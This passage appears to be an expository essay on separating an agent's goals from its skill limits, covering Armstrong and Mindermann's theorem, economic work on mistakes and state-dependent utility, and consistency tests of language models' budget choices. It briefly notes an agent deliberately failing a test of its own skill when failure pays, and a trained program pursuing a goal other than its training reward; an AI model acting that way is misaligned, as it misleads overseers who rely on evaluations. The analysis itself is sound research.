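Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is one line: p can be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. They also show that if a planner can return π at all, some reward function makes it do so. An observer who assumes the wrong planner will therefore often find a reward function that fits, and cannot detect the error from the behaviour.

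Suppose an agent faces a single choice between X and Y and always takes X. It may prefer X, prefer Y or be indifferent. A planner assigns an action to each of these three cases, so there are eight possible planners and 24 combinations of planner and preference. Twelve of these combinations produce an agent that takes X, four for each preference. An observer who initially thinks all eight planners equally likely, whatever the agent's preference, therefore learns nothing about that preference from seeing the agent take X.

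Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate. The table shows them for the agent that always takes X.

| Pair | Planner | Reward for X | Reward for Y | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns "take X" for any reward function | 0 | 0 | It wants nothing and takes X anyway |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | It wants X and gets it |
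| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | It dislikes X and always does what it likes least |

The greedy pair looks sensible here, but it can be built for any policy by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. For the chess novice who captured a pawn instead of giving checkmate, it implies that he wanted to make every move that lost him the game, and that he played perfectly. His moves also fit the explanation that he wanted to win but lacked the skill, which is only one of many compatible explanations.

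This ambiguity matters to anyone who acts on the inferred goal, such as a developer building an assistant to serve someone. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which holds for any policy π that the assistant might follow:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

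The assistant's regret is therefore at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. For any reward function R, a policy that earns more under R earns less under −R, and the assistant's regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of these regrets must be half that gap or more. Suppose one of X and Y is worth 1 and the other −1. An assistant that always chooses X may have a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever option is better, and no policy can guarantee less.

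Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about its reward function, but observing the agent in enough environments can resolve the part that matters. If the agent's planner is unknown, the ambiguity this adds remains no matter how many environments we observe.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit their data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. The degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure.

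Adding one short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, turns a program that describes a compatible pair into one that describes the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. The indifferent pair consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. The greedy pair needs the policy, a check on whether an action is the one the policy gives, and a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward. All three degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.

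Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. If p with reward function R explains the agent's behaviour, then −p with −R explains it equally well, because the two reversals cancel out. The explanation that the novice wants to win and plays badly is barely simpler than the explanation that he wants to lose and mistakes good outcomes for bad ones.

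Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the explanations people would find reasonable are much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with evidence about human beings. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of each such bias, as well as judgments on which people disagree. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about what was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments.

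This argument depends on the programming language, because the language determines how long the shortest program is. One could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward function and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which building a degenerate pair or reversing the signs adds at most a small number c to the length of the description. They rely on intuition to decide how small c must be, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

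This argument is weaker for simple programs than for people. Statisticians who favour simplicity commonly halve an explanation's weight for every extra bit of length. The obvious explanation of a chess program that looks two moves ahead and tries to win could be 20 bits shorter than the greedy pair, which would give it about a million times the weight. But writing both explanations in another, equally ordinary programming language might reverse that lead, so the conclusion would depend on the choice of language. For a large neural network whose skills nobody can describe briefly, the conjecture is about as plausible as it is for people.

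Other measures of simplicity face similar difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Limiting only the planner's complexity doesn't exclude the greedy pair, whose planner is very simple, and limiting only the reward function's complexity doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero. Requiring the two to be about equally complex doesn't solve the problem either, because an explanation could use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the others.

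### The same result in terms of feasible sets

The theorem can be restated without planners. Let K be the set of policies the agent can follow, and suppose the agent follows the best policy in K. If K contains only π, then π is the best policy in K under every reward function, just as a shopper who can afford only one bundle buys it whatever their tastes. If K contains every policy, then π must be optimal, and the greedy pair shows that for any π, some reward function makes it optimal.

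An observer who knows more about K can infer more about the agent's preferences. Suppose the options are X, Y and Z, and the agent takes the best one it can, which is X. If only X was feasible, all six ways of ranking the three without ties fit the choice. If Y was also feasible, only the three rankings that put X above Y fit, and if all three options were feasible, only the two that put X first do. The theorem is so sweeping because it doesn't restrict K.

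A skill limit on policies can explain more choices than a fixed limit on options. A fixed limit on the bundles the buyer could carry cannot explain why it took (0, 3) at one price list and (3, 0) at another, since it managed to carry both. But K could be fixed and contain only the policy of buying (0, 3) at the first prices and (3, 0) at the second. With only that policy available, the buyer's choices fit every preference. This implies that the buyer can take each bundle at one price list but not at the other. That sounds strange for shopping but less so for skill, since a chess novice may find a checkmate in one position and miss it in another that differs by a single pawn.

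### Mistakes and preferences in economics

Economists have also struggled to infer what is good for people from choices that may be mistaken. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that choices leave the question open even when people are perfectly rational. They imagine a person who would be happiest if a painful death were her only option but who, like anyone else, would choose cake whenever both were available. Letting her choose between a menu with only death and a menu with both doesn't help, because cake is still available to her when she makes that choice. Nobody believes that such people exist, but the evidence for that doesn't come from choices.

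Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can nevertheless infer both preferences and mistakes from choices if they make modest assumptions. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they recommend starting where a person's preference is obvious, so that the person's bets reveal their beliefs. The economist compares these beliefs with the true probabilities. If the two differ, the economist looks for a theory of the mistake that also applies elsewhere, and uses it to interpret choices where the preference is less obvious.

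For example, a person sees a fair coin land heads three times and is then offered two bets. One pays 120 on heads and 90 on tails, and the other pays 85 on heads and 120 on tails. She takes the second, although it pays less on average. She makes the mirror-image choice after three tails, but neither mistake before any flips. If she values money equally whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that the side that hasn't come up is more likely to come up next, which is the gambler's fallacy. After three heads, she also prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks is more likely, so she likes oranges better than apples.

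The method determines the planner where the reward is known, then applies it where the reward is unknown. It works only if the person makes the same mistake about fruit as about money. Kőszegi and Rabin also admit that a rational account can reproduce any such pattern, for instance by supposing that the person enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts what she will do in new situations, whereas the rational account needs a new assumption about her tastes each time. That is a good reason to accept a theory, but it relies on more than the behaviour already observed.

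Sometimes two plausible mistakes explain the same behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic and then asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her if she had underestimated the pain, but she may instead have lacked the self-control to carry out her plan, which would make her earlier choice the better guide. They suggest testing other predictions of the two explanations, but don't claim that such a test will always exist.

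### Beliefs, values and the agent's influence

A similar problem arises when an agent is unsure of its own skill. An agent might take X, worth 1, instead of trying for Y, worth 3, because it thinks it has only a 0.2 chance of getting Y. Trying for Y then has an expected value of 0.6. The expected value would be the same if Y were worth 1.2 and the agent thought its chance was 0.5, so its choice of X fits both explanations.

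Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes a person who ranks bets by adding up p(s) × u(f(s)) over all possible states of the world, where p(s) is the person's probability for state s, f(s) is what the bet pays in that state and u is its utility. Any other probabilities q that give every state some chance lead to the same choices if the utility in each state is multiplied by p(s)/q(s), because every product stays the same. For example, suppose a person doesn't care which of two prizes goes with an event and which with its absence. This fits a probability of 1/2 for the event if prizes are worth the same either way. It fits a probability of 1/3 equally well if prizes are worth 1.5 times as much when the event happens and 0.75 times as much when it doesn't.

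The economist Jacques Drèze proposed a remedy in his 1958 doctoral thesis: study events that the person can influence. One of his later examples is a sailor planning to cross the Atlantic, where a storm may break his mast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of money is worth 1 to him if the mast survives and 2 if it breaks, because he will have repairs to pay for. Sailing alone, he thinks the two outcomes equally likely. From his bets, an observer can learn only the probability of each outcome multiplied by the value of money in that outcome, which gives 0.5 and 1. The observer might conclude instead that he thinks the mast has a 2/3 chance of breaking and that money is worth 1.5 to him either way.

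Now suppose that he could take a crew, which would cut the chance of losing the mast to 0.2. The products become 0.8 and 0.4. Let *a* be the value of money if the mast survives and *b* its value if the mast breaks. The two probabilities have to add up to 1 whether or not he takes the crew, so

0.5/*a* + 1/*b* = 1 and 0.8/*a* + 0.4/*b* = 1.

Only *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 satisfy both equations, so the observer can now separate the sailor's beliefs from his values. This works only if the observer can infer all four products on a single scale from the sailor's choices among combinations of crew and bet, and if the value of money in each outcome does not depend on whether he took a crew.

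In general, the observer needs as many independent sets of probabilities as there are possible states. Drèze's sailor faces three states, because there may be no storm at all. A crew changes only the relative chances of the two storm outcomes, but waiting for tomorrow's weather forecast can supply the remaining variation. Drèze concedes that many, perhaps most, situations won't meet the full condition.

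Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, also uses the agent's influence to define probabilities that represent its beliefs. In Karni's approach, unlike in Drèze's original model, the observer can see the actions by which the agent exerts its influence. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, argues that influence isn't enough in general. The remedy also requires assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which bet the agent took, and the agent's choices can't confirm this.

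If an observer bets with an agent about the agent's own skill, the agent may fail deliberately when it would profit from failing. Separating beliefs from values correctly also matters in practice. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, show that someone who gets the separation wrong may design an incentive contract that leads an agent to act against that person's interests.

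### Unlimited data

In 2015, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem". The task is to find any reasonable representation of roughly what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought the problem was wide open even with these resources, and he expected it to remain hard even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

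Christiano was interested in AI systems that make better decisions than the people they learn from. A perfectly accurate model of a person would reproduce the person's mistakes. To do better, the system has to identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Predictive accuracy can't identify them, because every compatible pair of preferences and error model makes the same predictions. Christiano therefore called the model of the person's errors "the main affair". He thought that writing one would probably be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour, except for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right.

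Assessing an AI agent involves a similar difficulty. "It prefers X" and "it prefers Y but can't get it" predict the same behaviour today but may predict different behaviour once the agent becomes more skilled. Experiments alone don't remove the difficulty, because the table in Christiano's problem already includes what would happen with more time, larger prizes or easier tasks, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the whole table. To distinguish a goal from a skill limit, an experimenter must also assume something about how the agent's behaviour in one situation relates to its behaviour in another.

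There may also be no definite goal to find. Christiano thought it likely that progress in cognitive science would show the question to be badly defined. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) defend their earlier criticism of economists who assume that psychological errors hide the preferences of an inner rational agent. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* discusses Bernheim and Rangel's 2009 alternative, which defines welfare directly in terms of choice. That may suit an economist judging policies, but it won't help anyone predict what an agent would do with more skill.

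### People do read each other's goals

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann say their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone.

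*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* reports two experiments in which participants judged an agent's goal from its movements. Of the models tested, one that allowed the agent to change its goal along the way best predicted their judgments in both experiments, and one with a single fixed goal did poorly. When an agent took a roundabout route, participants readily concluded that it had changed its mind, though they might have concluded that it was bad at reaching its goal. These results show how people interpret behaviour, but not that their interpretations are correct.

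These assumptions probably work well for people because human skills tend to come together. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly follow a recipe, so if they don't cook, it is reasonable to think they don't want to. A program may be able to do one but not the other, so an observer who judges it like a person could easily mistake inability for reluctance. People's success at inferring what others want is therefore good evidence that some set of assumptions solves the problem for people, but much weaker evidence that the same assumptions suit an artificial agent.

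An agent's inner workings may help identify its goals where its behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Only one hand that Bob could hold would beat hers, and it is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and the better hand wins. Her call fits two goals that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he would.

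If Alice were a program, an observer might be able to work out her goal from her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But the observer would still have to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the variables in a brain have no labels. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but the observer would need further assumptions to interpret what she does.

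### Assumptions that restore identification

To separate goals from skill, an observer can fix the feasible set, fix the goal, restrict how skill varies, or measure skill independently. Each approach rules out some explanations of the agent's behaviour, and each needs evidence beyond the choices being explained.

The most convincing evidence that an option is feasible is that the agent reliably takes it under the same conditions when it has a known reason to. An experimenter can also make the options equally easy, for example by putting X and Y behind two identical buttons. If the agent still takes X 80% of the time, it is hard to argue that it couldn't take Y. Knowing which options are feasible isn't quite enough, because the anti-greedy pair, in which the agent has the opposite preferences and acts against them, fits even when the agent can easily press either button. The observer must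 also assume that the agent generally chooses what it prefers among its feasible options. Few people would dispute this for a choice between two buttons, but it becomes doubtful when choosing well takes skill.

Alternatively, the observer can assume the agent's goal in some setting and treat any failure to achieve it as a sign of limited skill. Kőszegi and Rabin do this when they assume that people want more money whichever way a coin lands. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, determine which patterns of apparent mistakes could come from someone who weighs the benefits of learning against its costs, and how far choices reveal those costs. With people, the experimenter can partly check the assumed goal by asking. Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid participants to report which rules of consistent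 choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then let them reconsider choices that broke those rules. Many revised their choices to fit the rules, which suggests that the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. For a trained program, the obvious goal to assume is the reward used in training, but the program may have learned to pursue something else.

An observer who assumes limits on how skill varies can compare choices made at different times. Dembo assumes that a person chooses rationally but makes random errors in carrying out the choice, and measures the amount of error from the person's choices across many menus. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes instead that mistakes disappear once the person has experienced the options, so that later choices reveal the preference. Retesting the agent can support or undermine these assumptions, because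 random errors should have no consistent direction and performance should stop improving once the agent has enough experience. If the agent is a program, the experimenter can also hold its skill roughly constant by leaving its parameters unchanged and clearing its memory between trials.

A wrong assumption about how an agent chooses can be worse than no assumption. A common model in inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring reward functions from behaviour, assumes that an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If an agent ends up with X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time, an observer using this model will conclude that X is worth about 1.4 more than Y on the model's scale, because the natural logarithm of 80/20 is about 1.4. But if the agent tries for Y every time and usually fails, it actually prefers Y, and more trials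 would only make the observer more confident in the error.

If an agent's skill can be measured independently, it doesn't have to be inferred from the same choices used to infer its preferences. Evidence might come from the physical limits of a robot's arm, a program's code, or tests on similar tasks. But a test measures ability only if the agent is trying, so the tester has to assume a goal for the agent during the test. This assumption matters much less when the agent succeeds, because repeatedly solving a hard problem shows ability whatever the agent wanted, unless it was lucky each time. An agent that fails may have been unable to solve the problem or may have had no reason to.

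## Consistency tests of language models when the budget is stated

An agent's goals are easiest to separate from its skill when the experimenter can describe all the available options in the instructions. For example, an experimenter can give a language model 100 points, list what a point buys, and ask how it wants to spend them. Every split is equally easy to type, so the model can choose any of them. Skill still matters, because the model has to read the prices correctly and work out what each split would buy.

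### Running the test

Chen, Liu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). They told the model to act as a human decision maker and pick the solutions it liked most. In each run, it made 25 decisions, each dividing 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. The two goods were either two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. With 100 runs for each pair, the model made 10,000 decisions.

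The test can detect inconsistent choices only if the budgets cross. If one budget lies entirely inside another, a buyer who spends everything can't make inconsistent choices across the two, because the bundle it picks from the larger budget is never affordable in the smaller one.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives another reason to draw prices at random. Suppose a buyer takes A when B costs the same, and later takes B when A is cheaper. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is still 1, because scaling the budgets down by any amount in the test removes the tied comparison and breaks the cycle. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the chooser always spends the whole budget. The proof also requires each choice to depend only on its own prices and income, which may not hold when a model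 can see its earlier answers.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as invalid if the model refused, used the wrong format or allocated points that didn't add up to 100. They discarded these answers and kept asking until they had 25 valid ones. This gives every run the same length, but it removes the splits that don't add up, which are the most direct sign that a model has trouble with the budget. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the proportion of invalid answers. There were hardly any under their standard conditions, but in the GPT-3.5 experiment the proportion rose to 9.8% when they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's output more random.

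The last step is to measure the test's power, as Bronars did, by finding what share of simulated random choosers violate GARP. On the budgets that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9% did, compared with 11% on the two budgets in the earlier table. So a model that satisfies GARP across all 25 budgets is almost certainly not choosing at random.

### What the models scored

GPT-3.5 satisfied GARP in 95 of 100 runs with risky assets, 89 with money now or later, 81 with money for itself or a stranger, and 92 with food. Its average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999. Chen and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with 347 Americans, whose average CCEI ranged from 0.963 for food to 0.985 for money now or later. But the 100 runs are repeated measurements of one program, whereas the human averages combine many people with different tastes.

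Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks on four later models. The two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored between 0.994 and 1.000, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.953 and 0.994.

A comparison between people and models is fair only if it uses the same measure on the same kind of budgets, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for the human panel that Aguiar and Kashaev reanalyzed. Only 20 of the panel's 154 members satisfied GARP, yet the panel's average CCEI was 0.870. Pass rates and average scores can rank groups differently. A group whose members all score 0.99 has a pass rate of zero, but its average is higher than that of a group in which 90% score 1 and the rest score 0.5, which averages 0.95. The panel also faced twice as many budgets as the models, with three goods instead of two, so its members had many more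 chances to contradict themselves.

### Passing by following a simple rule

A model can pass a consistency test by following a rule that ignores what the goods are. For example, if it always spends 50 points on each of two goods, its choices satisfy GARP on any set of budgets, because they are the best choices for someone whose utility is the product of the two quantities.

Chen and colleagues worried that GPT-3.5's choices might cluster in one area, so they checked whether it bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is −1 when relative quantity always falls as relative price rises. GPT-3.5 averaged between −0.951 and −0.992, and people between −0.673 and −0.826. This shows that the model responded to prices, but it doesn't rule out that the model always split its budget equally between the goods. A model that did so would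 score exactly −1, because half the budget buys fewer units of a good when its price rises.

The estimates that Chen and colleagues made of GPT-3.5's preferences are close to those for a different rule. They fitted utility functions that rank bundles by

α x₁^ρ + (1 − α) x₂^ρ,

where x₁ and x₂ are the two quantities, α is the weight on the first and ρ describes how readily the chooser swaps one for the other. (For risky assets, x₁ is the larger of the two payoffs.)

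| Choice between | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Money today or in a month | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Money for self or a stranger | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

For GPT-3.5, every number is close to 0.5. If both parameters are exactly 0.5, the chooser maximises √x₁ + √x₂, and the best quantity of each good is proportional to 1/p², where p is its price. Spending on a good is p times the quantity, so the chooser splits its points in proportion to 1/p, the exchange rate, which is the number of units that one point buys. If a point buys three units of one good or one unit of the other, the chooser spends 75 points on the first and 25 on the second.

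This rule about points would explain why GPT-3.5's estimates for risk, patience, generosity and food are so similar, though the averages don't prove that it followed the rule. If the estimates reflected its tastes, the similarity would be a coincidence. The human estimates vary much more from one pair of goods to another, as one would expect of people who care about what they are getting.

An observer can predict how the model will spend points on similar budgets without knowing whether a rule or a taste produced its choices, but the distinction matters for conclusions about other situations. An α of 0.512 for money shared with a stranger would ordinarily mean that the chooser cares about the stranger almost as much as about itself, but a program that splits points by exchange rate would produce nearly the same estimate without caring about either.

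The choices are also hypothetical because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an experimenter can't pay a language model. They found that removing the imaginary payment from the instructions had no substantial effect on consistency. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker, so its answers may reflect what it predicts such a person would choose.

Even a perfect CCEI on budget questions is no evidence about tasks in which skill limits the options. A model that divides points consistently may still be unable to write a working program or carry out a long plan. If it takes the easier of two jobs, an observer can't tell from its CCEI whether the harder job was in its feasible set.

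### Changing the wording but not the budget

An experimenter can test whether a model is following the budget or its wording by describing the same budget differently. Chen and colleagues changed "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". Every bundle still cost the same, but GPT-3.5's average CCEI fell to 0.901 for risky assets, 0.884 for money now or later, 0.698 for money shared with a stranger and 0.894 for food. The correlation between relative prices and the relative quantities it chose nearly disappeared for the first two and became positive, at 0.267, for shared money. People also became less consistent under the new wording, at least for risk and time, but their consistency fell by less.

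A preference over bundles can't explain this drop, because the bundles and their costs didn't change. A rule that depends on the printed numbers might explain part of it. Suppose good A costs 1 point, good B costs 4, and a model splits 100 points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt. The first wording gives the amount a point buys, 1 unit of A or 0.25 of B, so the model spends 80 points on A and 20 on B and gets 80 units of A and 5 of B. The second wording gives the prices, 1 and 4, so the model spends 20 points on A and 80 on B and gets 20 units of each.

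This model satisfies GARP under either wording alone. It maximises √x₁ + √x₂ under the first and always buys equal quantities under the second, as if the goods were useful only in pairs. The contradiction appears only when the experimenter pools the answers. On another budget, where A costs 1.2 points and B costs 3.6, the model buys about (62.5, 6.9) under the first wording, although (20, 20) would have cost only 96 points. At the original prices, it buys (20, 20) under the second wording, although (62.5, 6.9) would have cost only about 90 points. The pooled choices therefore reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other.

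This suggests testing the answers to each wording separately, then pooled. If the model passes within each wording but fails on the pooled answers, it is probably following a stable rule that depends on the wording, or consistently misreading one of the descriptions. If it also fails within a single wording, it may be making arithmetic errors, switching between rules or choosing without a stable preference. Andrews recommends a similar design, in which the experimenter first fixes the mathematical problem, then writes several descriptions of it and counts any conflict between the answers as a violation.

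GPT-3.5 failed within the second wording, so a single rule of this kind can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the model falls back on a "50-50 split" when a task is unfamiliar, because the phrase is common in text about sharing. But a model that always divided the points equally would have a CCEI of 1, as would one that always bought equal quantities. The conjecture can explain the fall in CCEI only if the model split equally on some budgets and did something else on others.

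### Changing the answer format

Answer format also affects consistency. The table gives average CCEI scores for choices between risky assets. The GPT-3.5 figures come from Chen and colleagues, who listed 11 options in the second format. The other figures come from Wang and colleagues, who listed 21.

| Model | Model states its own split | Model picks from a list | All 25 budgets in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
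| GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.843 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.739 |

Putting all 25 budgets in one prompt doesn't change any of the budgets, so the fall in consistency for Llama and Qwen probably reflects difficulty with the format. Wang and colleagues suggest that answering everything at once leaves less room for step-by-step reasoning. Listing options does change the feasible set slightly, because a model whose favourite split falls between two listed ones has to pick a nearby one. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfectly consistent when given the same lists, so the lists don't by themselves force violations. The smaller models probably handle lists badly, though they may instead have preferences that are harder to express in a list.

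Studies differ on whether role prompts affect consistency. Wang and colleagues assigned models a gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation, and none of these changed the CCEI significantly. But Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found that specialist roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Differences in the models, the budgets or the wording of the roles could explain the conflicting results.

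A role can also change what a model chooses without making its choices less consistent. In a separate set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, Wang and colleagues found that personas significantly changed the models' choices in 35.7% of comparisons. A consistent preference under one role may therefore not hold under another.

### A budget for moral answers

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) applied the method to opinions. Seror asked 39 models to rate five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, the model started from an extreme set of answers, such as 0 to everything, and had a budget of 12 units for moving away from it. Each step on one of the statements used 2 units and each step on the other four used 1, so moving further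 on one statement left less for the others.

Language models often make arithmetic mistakes, so Seror had them choose from a list of 100 randomly drawn answers that fitted the budget, instead of constructing their own. By my count, 521 answers use up the budget exactly in each round, so a model's favourite had only about a one in five chance of being listed. But Seror calculated the CCEI as if the model could have chosen any answer that fitted the budget, listed or not. A model with a perfectly stable preference could therefore violate GARP because its favourite was missing from some lists.

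Seror recognised that the short lists could force violations, so he didn't require the models to satisfy GARP. He generated 1,000 sets of random choices from the same lists each model saw, and tested whether the model's CCEI was higher than the CCEIs of at least 95% of those sets. Seven of the 39 models passed, two of them also at the stricter 99% level. The lowest CCEI among the seven was only 0.333. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed, so at least some of the seven are probably more consistent than chance, but any one of them could have passed by luck.

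Some models picked "Option 1" in every round. Seror shuffled the answers, so this rule produces random choices. A model that always splits the points equally makes perfectly consistent choices. Whether a model with a fixed habit passes the consistency test therefore depends on how the experimenter arranges the options.

Seror also estimated each of the seven models' ideal answers, most of which were close to 2.5, the middle of the scale. He concluded that the models mostly hold neutral moral positions. But his design treats high and low answers almost symmetrically, so a model that chose at random would also seem to have ideal answers near the middle. One of the seven, a small Llama model, answered 0 to all five statements when it had no budget constraint, yet its estimated ideal answers ranged from 2.2 to 2.8. Seror suggests that the zeros may reflect self-censorship. The model's constrained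 choices may instead have been mostly noise.

### Reading preferences from a single word

An experimenter who can look inside a model doesn't have to infer the strength of a preference from repeated choices. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, and made each model reply with a single token, such as "A" or "B". When the model draws its reply at random from these scores,

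P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ),

where u_A and u_B are the logits and τ is the temperature.

This is the same exponential rule that inverse reinforcement learning often assumes for an agent's mistakes. A language model's program uses this rule to pick each token, so the experimenter knows exactly how much randomness this step adds. But Buchanan and Foster still have to assume that the logits measure utility, up to a positive scale and a constant. If a logit also reflects a misreading of the menu or a bias toward the letter A, knowing the rule doesn't remove that error from the inferred utilities.

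They tested the assumption by changing features of the menu that shouldn't matter. Moving an option to a different position sometimes changed the value a model gave it. Adding a third portfolio that was strictly worse than another sometimes changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The models still ranked portfolios fairly consistently, and they almost always rejected one with a lower return and a higher risk.

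Swapping the order of two options can help separate a preference from a position effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for A is 1.0 higher than the logit for B when portfolio P is option A, and 0.2 lower when P is option B. If being listed as A always adds the same amount to the logit difference, that amount is 0.4 and the preference for P is 0.6. The model favours P in either position, but with a preference of 0.3 it would favour whichever portfolio was listed as A. Buchanan and Foster similarly found that the instability affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent.

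Requiring a one-token reply also limits skill, because the model can't work through the numbers before answering. Buchanan and Foster compare these replies to quick human intuition. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that models followed the axioms of expected utility much better when they used additional tokens for reasoning. An experimenter may therefore infer a different risk attitude from a model's one-token replies than from the answers it gives when it has room to calculate.

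Every model that Buchanan and Foster evaluated was risk-averse, though to different degrees. They also trained one openly available model to have particular levels of risk tolerance, and its choices afterwards closely matched the targets. An experimenter can therefore check the method against a known preference, but only for choices between portfolios that are all within the model's reach and whose returns and risks are stated in the prompt.

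## Testing whether one fixed skill limit explains the choices

An experimenter who sets the rewards can use an agent's choices to study its skill instead of its preferences. They change how much a correct answer is worth and see whether the agent's accuracy changes. In the earlier chess example, doubling the prize made the player who paid for thinking time search further but made no difference to the player with a deadline.

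The observer has to know when the agent was wrong, so the data must record the truth alongside each choice. Economists call this state-dependent stochastic choice data, where the state is the fact that determines which answer is right.

Dean and Neligh (2023) collected such data by showing 52 people displays of 100 coloured balls and asking whether 49 or 51 were red, with both equally likely. Each person made 50 guesses at each of four rewards. A correct guess earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points and a wrong one earned nothing, where each point was a one percent chance of winning $40. Paying in chances makes the relative values of the rewards known. Anyone who maximises expected utility and wants the $40 values a 40% chance of it exactly eight times as much as a 5% chance, whereas they might not value $40 eight times as much as $5.

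In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the experiment. The table gives the proportion of each kind of answer, pooled across all 52 people.

| Reward | Said 49, was 49 | Said 49, was 51 | Said 51, was 49 | Said 51, was 51 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 70 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
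| 95 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

### Two models and three conditions

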